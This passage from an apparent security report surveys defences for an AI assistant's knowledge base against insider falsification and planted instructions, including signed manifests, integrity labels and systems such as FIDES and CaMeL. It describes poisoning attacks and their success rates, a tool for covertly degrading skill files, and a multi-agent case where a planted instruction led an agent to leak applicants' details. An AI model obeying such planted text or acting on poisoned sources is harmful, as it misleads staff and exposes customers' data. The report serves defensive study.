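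Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) also found that carelessness was the most common cause. It attributed 53% of 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations to negligent staff, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to thieves with stolen credentials. The malicious share is much larger than Verizon's figures would suggest, partly because the two studies count different things. Ponemon studied only organisations that had already had a serious insider incident, and it counts the use of a stolen account as an insider incident. Verizon counts a thief from outside as external, whatever account the thief uses. DTEX, which sells insider-risk detection software, sponsored the Ponemon study.

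Neither study has a category for false documents. Verizon counts a breach only when data reaches someone who shouldn't have it, so a changed refund period wouldn't count. Ponemon's definition covers any incident that diminishes a company's core data, which could include a falsified policy, but its published summary doesn't show whether any incident involved one. The studies make it reasonable to expect more mistakes than sabotage in a knowledge base, but they don't show how many there are of either.

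### The search for real cases

There appears to be no documented case of an employee planting false text to mislead a company's AI assistant. The nearest examples involve other kinds of damage.

The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how an engineer in Beijing erased 89 terabytes of company models and training data to free server space for personal use. The engineer went to prison and had to pay damages. The case fits the insider view well, since the company noticed the loss, identified the culprit and had a remedy in court. But an altered sentence in a knowledge base would be harder to notice than missing data, because it doesn't halt anyone's work.

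Survey evidence suggests that some employees have a motive to sabotage their company's AI efforts. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,400 office workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. Among employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44% of the youngest group. Of those who admitted it, 30% said they feared losing their jobs to AI.

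In that survey, "sabotage" is a broad term that includes using unapproved AI tools, typing company secrets into public ones and refusing to use AI. Some respondents had tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective. That is closer to corrupting a knowledge base, but the article mentions nobody who falsified a document for an assistant to find. One of the two firms behind the survey, Writer, sells AI agents to businesses.

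The closest match is kokimemo's *Anti-distill Skill*, a software tool for employees who are asked to write down their know-how in "skill" files, which AI agents load when they carry out a task. Some employers were asking staff for these files in 2026. The tool rewrites a file before the employee hands it in, replacing the useful parts with jargon that is technically correct but of no practical help, and keeps the original for the employee. The user chooses how much of the substance to keep, from about 80% for a company that reviews submissions thoroughly to about 40% for one that only checks that a file has arrived.

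At the camping shop, a repair specialist could use the tool to submit a guide to mending tent poles that mentions all the right parts but leaves out the trick that makes the repair hold. The guide would come from the right person through the approved channel. A reviewer checking for false statements would find none, and only another specialist would notice the omission. The tool's maker presents it as resistance to employers who turn workers' experience into company property. There is no count of how many people have used it, so it is evidence that someone wanted such a tool but little evidence of how common the practice is.

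The absence of reported cases could mean that such attacks are rare. Employees with a grievance have simpler options, such as deleting files or taking customer lists with them. But a case becomes public only if somebody notices the false text, works out that it was deliberate and tells the outside world. If *n* attacks happen independently, and a share *d* of them are detected and a share *r* of the detected ones reach the public, then

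P(no public case) = (1 − *dr*)ⁿ

Suppose 100 attacks have happened, companies detected 5% of them, and 5% of those became public. The chance of hearing about none is then about 78%. If companies detected half and half of those became public, the chance would be practically zero. Nobody knows the real rates, but there are reasons to think they are low. A malicious change can look exactly like a typing error. Data breach laws mostly require companies to report exposed personal data, and a wrong refund period exposes none. A company that catches a culprit may also prefer to settle quietly.

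### What monitoring records

Companies that look for dangerous insiders rely mainly on logs. Their software records sign-ins, file access, changes to permissions and often email, and flags behaviour that is unusual for that person. On a shared drive, it can record who edited, shared or deleted a file, and when. This is useful once someone knows that a document is false. At the camping shop, the log could show that the manager's account changed the refund policy at ten past four on Tuesday, and which other files the same account accessed that day.

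The log is much less useful for discovering that the document is false. Changing the policy is part of the manager's job, and the log entry for a harmful edit looks the same as the entry for a corrected spelling. Verizon says insider breaches in general are hard to catch in real time because the people involved are using access the company gave them. Ponemon found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. When someone edits through an "Anyone" link, the log doesn't name them.

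Research on detecting insiders has concentrated on crimes other than poisoning. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tests a detection system on five scenarios, including bulk theft of files, seizure of administrator powers and leaks by email. None involves a false document. In the scenario closest to poisoning, an insider makes small changes to system settings over several days so that they pass for routine work. The paper also treats a compromised account as indistinguishable from its real owner in the logs, so the system is not designed to tell a manager from a thief using the manager's password.

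In simulated companies with eight malicious insiders each, the basic version of the researchers' system wrongly confirmed an average of 33.7 cases per run. When the researchers required several kinds of evidence before confirming a case, the average fell to 0.2, although confirmation took longer. This requirement works for theft, which leaves evidence such as unusual access, large downloads and outgoing transfers. But an employee who changes one number in one policy creates only a single ordinary event, so the system would probably never confirm the case.

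Loosening the rule creates a different problem. Suppose the camping chain's 1,000 staff make ten edits a day each, and the software wrongly flags one edit in a thousand. It will raise ten false alarms a day, or 2,500 in a working year of 250 days. If one edit a year is malicious and the software always catches it, only about one alarm in 2,500 is real, and whoever checks the alarms will have dismissed a great many before seeing it.

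More intrusive monitoring, for instance for signs of resentment or money trouble, might help narrow the search, but the law limits it. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) review these limits, mainly in the United States, in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. A Maine law enacted in 2026 also requires employers to state the purpose and restricts monitoring in employees' homes. Illinois bars employers from demanding access to personal online accounts.

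France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in 2023 for tracking workers through their handheld scanners. A German authority fined the clothing chain H&M about €35 million for keeping notes on employees' health and family problems. Neither fine was for logging who edited a shared file. The legal risk grows as monitoring moves from documents to their writers' private lives, where an employer would have to look for a motive. Gelman and colleagues recommend limiting detection to behaviour at work and leaving out personality traits and personal activities. They add that collecting too much can bury important alerts among trivial ones.

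Verizon recommends reviewing recent activity whenever someone with access to the most sensitive data resigns or loses their job, which avoids most of these difficulties. It says this simple step has caught numerous breaches. The camping chain could extend the review to shared documents by listing everything a departing employee had edited in the last month and asking a colleague who knows the policies to read the changes. That colleague would probably spot "300 days" at once. Because only a departure triggers the review, it would miss an edit by someone who stays and anything a customer writes to the assistant through the ticket form.

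## The view that only approved documents should be indexed

A colleague who reads a departing employee's recent edits may spot the false refund period, but by then clerks may have been using it for weeks. On a stricter view, somebody should read every change before the assistant can use it. The company would index only documents that a named person has approved, instead of whatever its staff save.

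This view is modeled on how careful companies release software. A programmer proposes a change instead of editing the program that customers are running, a colleague reviews it, and the company publishes a numbered version that it can withdraw if something goes wrong. Schneider recommends "treating every document like code". Under this approach, only a few people at the camping chain could publish to the knowledge base, and every page would have an owner responsible for its contents. Approvals would expire, so an old policy would drop out of the index unless its owner renewed the approval. Tickets, mail and web pages would go into a separate index or stay out altogether.

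An approved collection is small enough for people to review every change. Nobody could check all 10,000 of the chain's daily edits, but if the approved collection holds 300 policies and each changes twice a year, reviewers have 600 changes a year to read, or two or three per working day. Review also catches honest mistakes, which software that looks for suspicious behaviour misses. The rejected draft with the 60-day refund period would never reach the assistant, because nobody approved it.

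### From a proposed change to an indexed page

A change to the refund policy might go through these steps:

1. The support manager proposes the new text. The software records the manager's account and the time.
2. The policy's owner, who is a different person, sees the old and new versions side by side. If "30 days" has become "300 days", the software highlights that line.
3. Once the owner approves, the software computes a hash of the file, a fingerprint derived from its contents. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Adding one zero to "30" produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same one.
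4. The owner signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the owner should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
5. The software adds the file to the manifest, the list of approved documents. Each entry holds the file's hash, version number, author, owner and expiry date, and the company signs the whole list.
6. The indexing program recomputes the hash of every file it is about to read and skips any file that doesn't match the manifest. Only then does it cut the text into chunks, and it marks each chunk with the version it came from.

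Under this rule, the supplier who received an editable link to the refund policy could still change the file, but the new hash would not match the approved one, so the index would keep the approved text.

The manifest needs version numbers because an old signature stays valid. Without them, someone could put last year's refund policy back in the folder, and it would pass the check.

If a false text gets through review, the company can reinstate the previous manifest and rebuild the index from it, along with any summaries or stored answers that came from the bad version. To find the customers who received a wrong answer, it needs a record of what the assistant retrieved. SC Media, in a series produced with the security non-profit OWASP, recommends "detailed logging of all retrieval operations".

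A hash of the original file doesn't protect the chunks in the index, because an administrator could alter a chunk while the file still matched the manifest. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by other researchers that detects such changes. Each chunk carries a signature and a Merkle proof, a short series of hashes showing that the chunk belongs to the signed collection. The system withholds a claim if any of its supporting chunks fails the check.

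Approving a document is also little help if the software indexes it inaccurately. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) examined an open-source assistant that serves as a template for other developers, and found flaws that could corrupt its answers or make it take in documents inaccurately.

### Why the author should not be the approver

The rule that one person writes and another approves is much older than AI assistants. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson observed that military security focused on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. The read check in today's assistants, like military security, focuses on keeping secrets.

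Clark and Wilson proposed that people should change important records only through approved programs, called transformation procedures. In their model, the system stores which person may run which program on which records, and separate verification procedures check that the records are still consistent. At the camping chain, the publishing software would be a transformation procedure, and comparing the index with the manifest would be a verification procedure.

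The model also requires separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. When a company buys something, one employee orders it, another records its arrival, and a third compares the order, delivery and invoice before paying. A dishonest buyer who invents an order needs accomplices to get it paid. Similarly, an employee who wants to plant a false refund period needs a careless or dishonest approver. The person who decides who may approve documents should not also approve them, because that person could then both write a document and approve it.

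The effect on risk is easy to write down:

P(text gets in) = P(someone submits it) × P(the reviewer approves it)

If the reviewer catches four out of five false changes, the chance that one gets in falls to a fifth of what it would be without review. Someone who has stolen one password also needs a second one to approve the change. But if the owner approves changes without reading them, review stops almost none of the false ones.

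Clark and Wilson also required any program that accepts data from outside, such as a typed form, to either turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever the input. A program that checks whether a date is in the right format can meet that standard. Nobody can certify that a language model will handle every possible ticket correctly, so a person must read its summary of tickets before the summary can become an approved document.

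### What provenance proves

Provenance is the record of who wrote a text, where it came from and how it has changed. With signatures and hashes, it can prove that the holder of a particular key registered a particular text and that the text hasn't changed since. It can't prove that the text is true or that the right person used the key. If the manager and the owner both overlook the extra zero, the false policy still has a matching hash and two valid signatures. If a thief uses the owner's key, the signature looks exactly like the owner's.

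*Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) presents a format for delivering reports together with their evidence. Each package contains a list of hashes and separate signature files for the producer and the approver. Rhodes and Kang write that a signature "does not make every statement true". They recomputed the hashes in four packages and every hash matched, but they point out that this doesn't establish who the approver was.

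Liu and colleagues go further and have a committee of experts score each document before the assistant can use it. The experts vote secretly, and anyone can verify the total. Liu and colleagues define the score as the committee's endorsement and warn that a high score doesn't mean the content is correct or safe. Adding reviewers makes a mistake less likely, unless they all rely on the same wrong source.

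### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them, and its first recommendation is close to the approval view: "To the extent possible, only use data from authoritative sources."

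The agencies also recommend a signed, append-only record of every change, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. They want hashes to detect tampering, and they want whoever makes a revision to sign it. Their specific advice on signatures concerns data that changes a model's parameters, so a company has to extend it to retrieved documents itself. They allow for deleting material that is no longer relevant, which an expiry date would require. Like the developers, they warn that provenance data alone doesn't show whether content is true.

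The American standards institute NIST lists data poisoning among the security risks in its 2024 profile for generative AI, and recommends governance, provenance and testing measures. OWASP's 2026 security guide to retrieval-augmented generation treats retrieval and generation as separate parts to protect. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

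All of this is advice. None of it measures how many attacks a manifest would stop.

### A test on building regulations

The most direct evidence comes from Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. It tests an assistant that answers questions about British building rules, such as how wide an escape stair must be.

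The assistant runs on LightRAG, an open-source program. LightRAG cuts documents into chunks, as usual, but it also uses a language model to identify the things each chunk mentions and the relationships between them, and to write short descriptions of both. It then merges descriptions from different documents into a network called a knowledge graph. When someone asks a question, the prompt can include both chunks and descriptions.

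The index held two official volumes, split into 850 chunks. The test had 150 questions, each run three times. The attacker could add documents but not change existing ones. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal.

With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded in most runs for 33 of the 150 questions (22%). A second attack, aimed at the relationships in the graph, succeeded for 22 questions. The strict definition of success understates the damage, because the correct value was missing from about 60% of answers under the first attack.

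The thesis then tests three defences against the graph attack, using 72 poisoned questions and 78 untouched ones. The first is a filter that gives chunks a much better score if their file's name and hash are in the manifest. The second checks the graph's numbers against a table of official values. The third withholds an answer if a separate model can't confirm it from the cited text.

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Untouched questions answered correctly |
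|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Check of graph values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Check of answers | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest filter and check of answers | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The manifest filter was the only defence that stopped most attacks and still left the assistant useful. Adding the answer check stopped every attack, but the assistant then refused most questions, including legitimate ones.

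The filter completely blocked false documents from reaching the model through chunks. In one run with the defences on, these documents supplied about 55 candidate chunks per poisoned question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from them. The filter excluded their chunks because the files weren't on the list, without judging whether the content was false.

Five of the 216 attempts against the filter still succeeded, and none of those answers cited a false document's chunk. Yingyan He attributes all the remaining successes to the descriptions in the graph. LightRAG wrote these when it indexed the false documents, and they carried no record of their source document, so the filter couldn't remove them. The thesis examines the full prompts for only two such questions, three times each. The false claim was in the descriptions all six times and never in the chunks. For the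 other successes, this route is inferred, but the inference is strong because none of 450 answers from the clean index adopted the attacker's value.

A second test used a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety rules and 20 questions that depended on it. Without the amendment in the index, the assistant answered 3 correctly. With the amendment indexed and on the manifest, it answered 16 correctly. With the amendment indexed but missing from the manifest, it answered 17 correctly, so the filter had no apparent effect. Like the poison, the amendment's wording reached the model through the descriptions. It appeared there for 14 of the 16 questions where it was distinctive enough to trace, and never in the chunks.

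The filter therefore seemed to exclude unapproved documents without any downside partly because it didn't fully exclude them. If the check had run before indexing, LightRAG would never have written descriptions of the false documents. But it would not have described the amendment either, and the score on those 20 questions would probably have been close to 3. The thesis still recommends checking before indexing, with a controlled process for admitting official amendments.

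These results come from one program, one language model and a very small collection. The filter's effect on honest questions also depended on its settings. One version stayed within the thesis's preset limit on lost accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Another, which used a different part of the graph, lost 32 points.

Reviewers would still have to recognise a forged amendment. The thesis reports a separate test, without defences, in which three invented notices of rule changes were added. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. An approver who expects regular amendments might also accept such a notice, unless the process requires checking it on the government's site.

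### Ranking sources instead of excluding them

A company that finds a manifest too strict can keep all its documents and give more weight to the reliable ones. The simplest method is to tell the model how far to trust each passage. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a trust score to every passage, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 for questionable ones. On one set of questions, the success rate of the paper's attack fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. That is a large improvement for one added sentence, but nearly half the attacks still worked, even though the researchers already knew which sources to mark down.

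Another method changes the search. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

They give government documents a weight of 0.90 and text from users 0.40. If the camping chain used the same weights for its policies and tickets, a policy with a similarity of 0.70 would score 0.63. A ticket with a similarity of 0.85 would score 0.34 and rank below the policy.

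The researchers tested this with ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But the number of places held by misleading documents fell only from 16 to 14 out of 50, and for two questions it rose. The misleading documents were labeled accurately, for example as "user-generated". An attacker who could label one as a government document would avoid the penalty.

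Both methods need someone to decide how reliable each source is. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it by comparing sources with one another. Their system, RA-RAG, asks every source the same test questions and takes a vote. Sources that agree with the result gain weight, and the system repeats the vote until the weights settle. A source's final weight is

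*v* = *Nw* − 1

where *N* is the number of sources and *w* is the share of its answers that matched the vote.

In one example with six sources, two gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, one gave the correct date, November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple vote would choose 2018. But the two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them a combined weight of 1.48. The correct source had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote chose 2017.

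This works well for news, where many outlets report the same facts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder for specialised topics with few sources to compare. A company's current refund period may appear in only one official document, while a hundred old tickets mention the previous period. They also note that a reliable source can suddenly spread false information if someone hacks its account. The hacked account would keep its high weight until the next update.

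### Keeping the assistant current

The main objection to approval is that it delays updates and leaves out much of what people want to ask about. The delay matters more for documents that change often. If a document changes *c* times a year and each approval takes *d* days, the assistant's copy is out of date for roughly *cd*/365 of the time. For a refund policy that changes twice a year and takes a week to approve, that is about 4%, and the company can avoid even that by approving the new policy before it takes effect. A stock notice that changes every day would always be out of date, so it should come directly from the stock system.

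Approving documents doesn't stop an assistant from confusing versions either. Yingyan He also tested questions on two larger collections of only official documents, including several editions of the same rules. In each, one of five answers about dates presented a rule as current 18 days before it took effect. The manifest therefore needs a start date as well as an expiry date, and the assistant has to receive both with the text. The thesis recommends that answers cite the document, edition and start date they rely on.

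Reviewing everything would take far more work than it is worth. The camping chain would need more than 40 full-time reviewers to check the 10,000 daily edits on its shared drive, even at two minutes each. Reviewing the 600 policy changes made each year, at 20 minutes each, would take about 200 hours. Approval is practical for policies, price lists and safety instructions, where one wrong sentence can affect many answers.

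Indexing only approved documents doesn't suit mail and tickets. A customer's complaint is useful as a record of what the customer wrote, whether or not it is true, so approving it as fact would make no sense. A clerk could also answer the complaint in the time it would take a reviewer to read it.

A separate index solves part of the problem. When the clerk asks how long customers have to return a tent, the assistant can search only the approved policies, so no ticket can affect the answer. When the clerk asks what a customer wrote last week, it can search only the tickets. But many questions need both, such as whether a particular customer is owed a refund. The assistant then has to read the policy and the ticket together, which puts the customer's text back in the same prompt as the company's rules. Unless something limits what the ticket may influence, it can affect how the assistant applies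 those rules.

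## The view that anyone may write if each source's influence is limited

Like refund decisions, sorting mail, summarising complaints and comparing suppliers' offers require text from strangers. A company that wants help with such work can let the assistant read almost anything and limit the effect each text can have.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that words that are harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. On this view, the shop should set payment rules that apply to every ticket, so it doesn't have to work out which tickets are malicious.

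### The low-water-mark rule

The idea comes from military computing. Kenneth Biba set it out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force by the non-profit research company MITRE. Military computers already had rules about who could read secrets, and Biba wanted similar rules about who could change information. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many people needed to read it, but a false entry could disrupt military logistics in an emergency. One secrecy level couldn't both let everyone read the data and stop nearly everyone from changing it, so Biba gave information a separate integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage would cause.

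Programs have integrity levels too. The report describes several policies, of which the low-water-mark policy is the easiest to apply to an assistant. When a program *s* reads an object *o*, such as a file, the program's new level is the lower of the two:

level′(*s*) = min(level(*s*), level(*o*))

From then on, the program may change only objects at or below its new level. Its level never rises again unless someone restarts it.

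Biba proved that under this rule information can't move to a higher level, even through a chain of programs. When a program reads something at a lower level than its own, it drops to that level, and it can't write to anything above its own level. Text from a customer's email therefore can't end up in a file with a higher level than the email.

For an assistant, the rule becomes

label(answer) = min label(*d*), taken over every text *d* that the answer draws on

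A text's integrity label records how much the company trusts its source. The company trusts an answer no more than the least trusted text used to produce it.

### A refund with three sources

Suppose the camping chain uses three levels. Text that the board has approved gets a 3, text that only staff can write gets a 2, and anything an outsider can write gets a 1. A customer emails to return an unused tent 36 days after buying it. The clerk asks the assistant whether a refund is due, and it retrieves three texts:

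- the refund policy (level 3), which gives customers 30 days
- a staff wiki page (level 2), which tells clerks to count from the delivery date if the courier was late
- the customer's email (level 1), which blames the courier for delivering the tent ten days after the purchase

The answer's label is min(3, 2, 1) = 1. The assistant may still tell the clerk that a refund seems to be due, because only 26 days have passed since the delivery date the customer gave. If it shows the label of each source, the clerk can see that the date came only from the customer and check it with the courier.

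The company also sets a minimum level for each action:

| Action | Minimum level | Policy only (3) | Policy and wiki (2) | All three texts (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show an answer with its sources | 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Save a draft reply for the clerk | 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit the staff wiki | 2 | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Issue a refund | 3 | Allow | Refer to the clerk | Refer to the clerk |

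The assistant refers the refund to the clerk because the clerk has the authority to pay it. It refuses to edit the wiki because the clerk isn't one of the 12 employees who may do so. Both decisions would be the same if the email contained a hidden instruction to pay, because the rule doesn't depend on what the email says. So an honest customer also has to wait for the clerk.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

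The rule, applied this simply, would stop an assistant from doing much after it had read a single email. In 2025, Microsoft and Google DeepMind each presented a system that reduces this problem by separating the model that plans the work from the text it works on. Both systems use information-flow control, which tracks labels on data as it moves through a program and checks them before the program acts.

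Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's system, FIDES. Suppose a user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. FIDES fetches the emails and labels them as untrusted. It also records who is allowed to read them.
2. It stores the text in a variable, a named slot in its memory. The planning model sees only the name of the slot.
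3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. FIDES puts the summary in another slot with the same low label.
4. The planning model asks FIDES to send the contents of that slot to the colleague.
5. FIDES checks the labels before acting. It allows a payment only if the planning model chose it without having seen untrusted text. It can also allow a message if everyone who will receive it was already allowed to read the contents.

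An instruction hidden in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads it.

Some tasks depend on the text's contents. If the planning model only needs to check whether an email contains a meeting request, the second model can be restricted to answering "yes" or "no", so its answer can't contain an instruction. If the planning model needs the whole text, it can open the slot, but doing so lowers its own label.

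Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a text. When the assistant combines two texts, it merges their lists, so the label on an answer would list everyone who could have written any of the texts behind it.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter about planning, because one model writes a complete program from the user's request and descriptions of the available tools before the system reads any data. A second model, again without tools, processes the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can check it against the company's policies before each action.

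In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new step. If the program pays a refund whenever the delivery date is recent enough, a customer can still trigger the payment with a false date, unless a separate policy requires the date to come from the courier.

### What the protection costs

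Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a public set of 97 tasks and 629 security tests in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat (Slack) accounts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. Hiding the untrusted text cut this to 21. Adding the label checks cut it to three by the benchmark's scoring, and the researchers examined those three and concluded that none was a real success.

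The labels in this test were probably better than a company's would be, because the researchers marked as untrusted every kind of field that any of the attacks used. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's stronger o1 model.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Points lost with FIDES |
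|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 14.0 |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 40.0 |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 33.3 |

With GPT-4o, the losses ranged from 16 to 46 points. Banking lost the most because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Office workers do this routinely, but the rule is meant to stop the agent from doing it.

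Findings differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger reduction when they tested it with five models in systems where one agent hands work to others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

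On a separate set of attacks adapted from AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. On these figures, a company using either model would give up more than one task in eight to stop attacks that almost always fail anyway. The case for CaMeL is stronger against attackers who adjust their text until an attack works. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which such attackers had some success against every leading model.

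The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, someone had planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but included a summary containing it in a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers made the agents pass data separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded. Separating them lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

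### Who assigns the labels

All of this depends on someone deciding which texts to trust. Nobody is going to grade every file on a company's shared drive, but the company can label whole sources instead. The camping chain could make four decisions, one each for its wiki, drive, ticket form and mailboxes. Where the software allows, it could also label parts of a text separately. For example, mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, so the assistant could trust the address on an email but not the message.

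A label for a whole source is wrong whenever the source's permissions are wrong. If a supplier has an editable link to the refund policy, someone outside the company can write at level 3. The chain would need a manifest of approved versions to protect that level, so this approach doesn't fully replace approval. Also, if an employee pastes a customer's email into the wiki, the text moves from level 1 to level 2.

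Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* explain why labels can't remove the need to trust people. Anyone with write access can add bad information without having read anything, whereas leaking a secret requires having read it. In the ConfusedPilot example, Alice and Eve are both employees, so a label for staff documents would give Eve's false sales report the same level as Alice's genuine one.

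Costa and colleagues suggest that software could raise a document's label after scanning it for hidden instructions. That would save work, but they warn against relying too much on such scans, because a scanner that sometimes misses an instruction can't support a firm guarantee.

### When everything sinks to the lowest level

The main practical problem with the low-water-mark policy is that a program can lose access to its own work by reading the wrong file. Biba acknowledges this in the MITRE report, calling it "rather disagreeable behavior". He also considered letting the program write anyway and lowering the label of whatever it changed, but careless use would then eventually leave every file at the lowest level.

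An assistant that reads many passages at once would reach that level quickly. If a share *p* of the retrieved chunks come from trusted sources, and each chunk is independent of the others, the chance that all *n* chunks are trusted is

P(all trusted) = *p*ⁿ

When 90% of chunks are trusted, the chance that a prompt contains only trusted chunks is 59% with five chunks and 35% with ten. If only half are trusted, the chance with five chunks is about 3%.

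One remedy is to retrieve less. A question about the standard refund period needs only the approved policies, so the assistant doesn't need to retrieve the tickets. Another is to keep untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does. In the o1 tests, the ordinary agent completed 17.1% of the Slack tasks with label checks alone, while FIDES completed 54.3%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft later improved on this with an agent called PRUDENTIA, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). They gave the planning model the labels and the rules so that it could look for a plan that avoided opening untrusted text. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone for approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES.

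Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual figures exaggerate the loss. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that could do anything, but many agents already ask a person before taking a consequential action. When both kinds of agent could ask without limit, PRUDENTIA completed 80.0% of the tasks and the ordinary agent 72.3%. Many of the tasks counted as lost are therefore tasks that have to wait for a person.

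The extra planning costs money. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with label checks. The researchers had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

### Approval by habit

Referring an action to a person helps only if that person reviews it carefully. A clerk who approves forty honest refund requests a day may soon click "approve" without reading the details, a problem security researchers call confirmation fatigue. A malicious request will look much like the others, so the clerk may approve it too.

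The best reply is that labels let an agent ask for approval less often. An agent without labels has to ask about every consequential action, because it can't tell which ones untrusted text may have influenced. With GPT-5, the ordinary agent needed 52 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and PRUDENTIA needed about 7. PRUDENTIA also follows a fixed rule for when to ask, so a planted document can't make it skip the request.

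Part of the reduction comes from letting the user endorse a text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten things to do. The user reads and endorses the email once, rather than answering ten requests, and the agent does the rest. This suits a careful reader, but if the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too.

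No real users took part in these tests. The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would approve the honest ones and stop the malicious ones. The results show that people would be interrupted less often, but not how carefully they would read the remaining requests.

### False facts and Cordon-MAS

Restricting the assistant's actions doesn't control what the clerk believes. If the customer invented the late delivery, the assistant will correctly decline to issue the refund, but the clerk may read the date, believe it and issue the refund manually.

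Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. In one AgentDojo test, the planted text only tries to get the agent to recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES doesn't block that, because no rule forbids the agent from writing a sentence. They reply that the sentence still carries a low label, and that the software could show the user this label or withhold the sentence because of it. That would help the clerk with the delivery date, but not with a false refund period in a file that the company labels as trusted.

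Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, apply the same separation to facts. Their system prevents the model that writes the answer from reading any retrieved document:

1. An extractor reads the documents and reduces each one to short claims, such as "refund period: 300 days", with a note of the source.
2. An auditor, which sees only the claims, gives each one a risk score and rejects any that score above 0.65.
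3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A final model writes the answer from those claims.

The risk score for a claim *c* is

*R*(*c*) = *I*(*c*) × (1 − *S*(*c*))

Here *I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim. *S* is the share of claims on the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. Suppose the false refund period has an influence of 0.8. If no other document supports it, its risk is 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. If half the other claims agree with it, its risk falls to 0.4 and it passes.

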